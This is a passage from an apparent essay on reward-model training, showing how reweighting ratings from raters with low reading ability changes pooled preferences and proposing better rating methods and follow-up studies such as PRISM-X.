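Weighting the ratings can change which group's preference wins, but the reward model still gives everyone the same ranking. In the earlier example, raters chose between a full page of headache advice and two short sentences. If people who find reading hard are 10% of the raters but 30% of the population, correct weights lower the pooled preference for the full page from 64% to 52%, and the page still wins. If they were 40% of the population, it would fall to 46%, and the assistant would favour the short answer for everyone, although the other 60% of people usually prefer the page.

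PRISM has seven people with basic English, and counting each of them ten times would magnify their personal quirks along with whatever they have in common. Weighting also cannot add the opinions of people who gave no ratings because they could not read the consent form.

Raters who struggle with reading could point out that a page of advice is too long, which graduates might not notice. But like any other raters, they could not tell from a seven-word request whether the person who wrote it needs an ambulance. A wider range of raters improves judgements of style, length and tone much more than judgements of whether an answer met a need that the request left out.

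To get better ratings, developers would need to change what raters see and when they rate. Raters could see the whole case before comparing two replies, or judge a question by the reply that follows it, as in Zhang, Knox and Choi's method. People who have difficulty reading could listen to the answers and respond aloud. A service could also ask users some days later what they did and how it turned out, which would be better evidence than a thumbs-up.

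Such follow-ups would have to reach people who are hard to retain. About 35% of PRISM's participants returned for PRISM-X, but only five of the 43 who had not finished secondary school did.
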